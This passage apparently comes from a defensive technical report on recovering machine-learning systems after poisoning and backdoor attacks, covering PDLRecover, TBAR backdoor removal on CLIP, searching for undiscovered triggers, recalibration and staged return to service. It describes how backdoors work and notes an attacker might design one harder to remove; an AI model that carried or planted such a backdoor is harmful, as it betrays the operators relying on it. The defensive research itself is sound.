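Work from 2025 offers better results in narrower cases. Li and colleagues consider models that several participants train together by exchanging updates instead of data. Once the others have identified a malicious participant, they could start again without it, but that takes a lot of computation. PDLRecover instead uses stored updates to estimate what the honest participants would have contributed:

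new gradient ≈ stored gradient + H × (recovered weights − original weights)

The gradient measures how a participant's loss changes with the model's weights, and H estimates how the gradient changes with those weights. For a model with one weight, suppose the stored gradient was 0.6 when the weight was 2.0, and H is 0.5. If the recovered model has a weight of 1.6 at the same point in training, the estimated gradient is 0.6 + 0.5 × (1.6 − 2.0) = 0.4.

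Errors in these estimates can build up, so the participants periodically calculate exact updates and finish with a round of ordinary training. In simulations, the recovered model performed about as well as a retrained one and took much less time to produce. The method works only if the participants stored their updates before the attack. To protect the stored updates, it splits each one into encoded shares.

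### Removing a backdoor directly

An operator who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor without finding the poisoned records. Abdelraheem and colleagues do this by first making the backdoor stronger:

1. Train a copy of the model further on a small set of examples that contain the trigger and the attacker's chosen answer.
2. Subtract the original weights from the new ones. The difference approximates the direction in which the backdoor changed the model.
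3. Subtract a multiple of that difference from the original weights, and use a validation set to choose the multiple.

For example, if a weight rises from 0.8 to 1.0 in the first step and the multiple is 1.5, its repaired value is 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The researchers tested the method, TBAR, on the image model CLIP with three kinds of trigger, using 2,000 examples for each repair. The table gives average results for a visible patch, the hardest of the three to remove. Attack success is the share of images with the trigger to which CLIP gave the attacker's chosen label.

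| Dataset | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair | Attack success before repair | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 91.4% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR100 | 88.8% | 85.6% | 99.96% | 0.02% |
| ImageNet | 67.2% | 63.9% | 93.6% | 2.0% |

For the two less visible triggers, attack success fell from over 99% to less than 0.2%. The correction calculated from the ImageNet model also worked on models with the same kind of backdoor for the other two datasets, so an operator with several affected models may not have to repeat all the work for each.

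These results are much better than the earlier unlearning results but don't overturn them. The method needs examples of the trigger, and the tests used common triggers in image models. An attacker who expected this repair might design a backdoor that is harder to separate from the model's ordinary abilities.

When the trigger is unknown, the operator can try to reconstruct it from the model. Abdelraheem and colleagues report that combining TBAR with reconstructed triggers removed backdoors while preserving more than 90% of the model's accuracy on clean images. The usual alternative, further training on clean data, can erase useful knowledge and is less effective against more sophisticated attacks.

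### Testing for a trigger nobody has found

Good results on ordinary files show that a repair did not damage the detector, but they reveal little about whether a second backdoor remains. To check for one, the operator has to search for its trigger, for example by looking for a single small change that makes many different malicious files appear harmless.

Such a change may also be an ordinary weakness that nobody planted. Testing it on a second detector, trained separately on trusted data, helps tell which it is. A change that fools both detectors is probably an ordinary weakness, which still needs fixing, while one that fools only the repaired detector is more likely to be a backdoor.

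Finding no backdoor in the detector is useful evidence only if the search method reliably finds backdoors. The operator can test the method by having one team plant a different backdoor in each of 20 copies of the detector and another team search for them. If the second team finds all 20, the operator can be 95% confident that the method detects at least 86% of backdoors of that kind, because a method that detected 86% would find all 20 only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

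Suppose the operator thought there was a 20% chance that a second backdoor remained. If the search would detect 86% of such backdoors and finds none, the chance falls to

0.20 × 0.14 / (0.20 × 0.14 + 0.80) = 3.4%

The calculation covers only triggers similar to the 20 that the first team planted. The operator should therefore include several kinds of trigger among those 20, and keep auditing files that the repaired detector releases with high confidence.

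### Recalibrating and returning to service

A repair can make a model's confidence wrong even if it removes the backdoor. In the CIFAR100 test, TBAR reduced accuracy by about 3 percentage points. If a model's average confidence matched its accuracy before such a repair and did not change, the model would then be overconfident by about 3 points. Rollback causes a different problem, because the older version was calibrated for the files of its time.

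The attacker may also have tampered with the calibration data, so the operator has to remove any of its records that came from compromised sources. The operator then recalibrates, as after any retraining. Until the daily audit has supplied enough new calibration files, the operator can refer more files to analysts or use older records from sources known to be clean.

The repaired detector can first run alongside the fallback without making decisions. If it passes this trial, it can handle 10% of the files and then all of them. NIST, NSA and CISA advise verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The agent should also start with few permissions and gain more in stages. Before the detector gets more files or the agent gets more permissions, testers should repeat the original attack and try to adapt it to the repair.

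### Judging how fast the recovery was

Time to detect is the period from the start of an attack to its discovery, and time to restore is the period from containment to normal service. Average detection times tend to look too short because they leave out undiscovered attacks. Short log retention makes them look shorter still by hiding when an attack began. Drills give a fairer measure because the organisers know exactly when they started the simulated attack.

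The two times also have different costs. Suppose an attacker gets ten malicious files a day past the imagined detector, and the operator takes 30 days to detect the attack and one more to contain it. At the earlier illustrative cost of $1,000 per file, the 310 files cost $310,000. The fallback then requires 200 reviews a day for 14 days at $10 each, which costs $28,000. Detecting the attack a day sooner would save $10,000, compared with $2,000 for restoring service a day sooner.

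If the attack resumed and went unnoticed for just as long, it would cost another $310,000. Keeping the fallback for one more day of tests is worth the $2,000 cost if the tests reduce the chance of that happening by more than about 0.65 percentage points.
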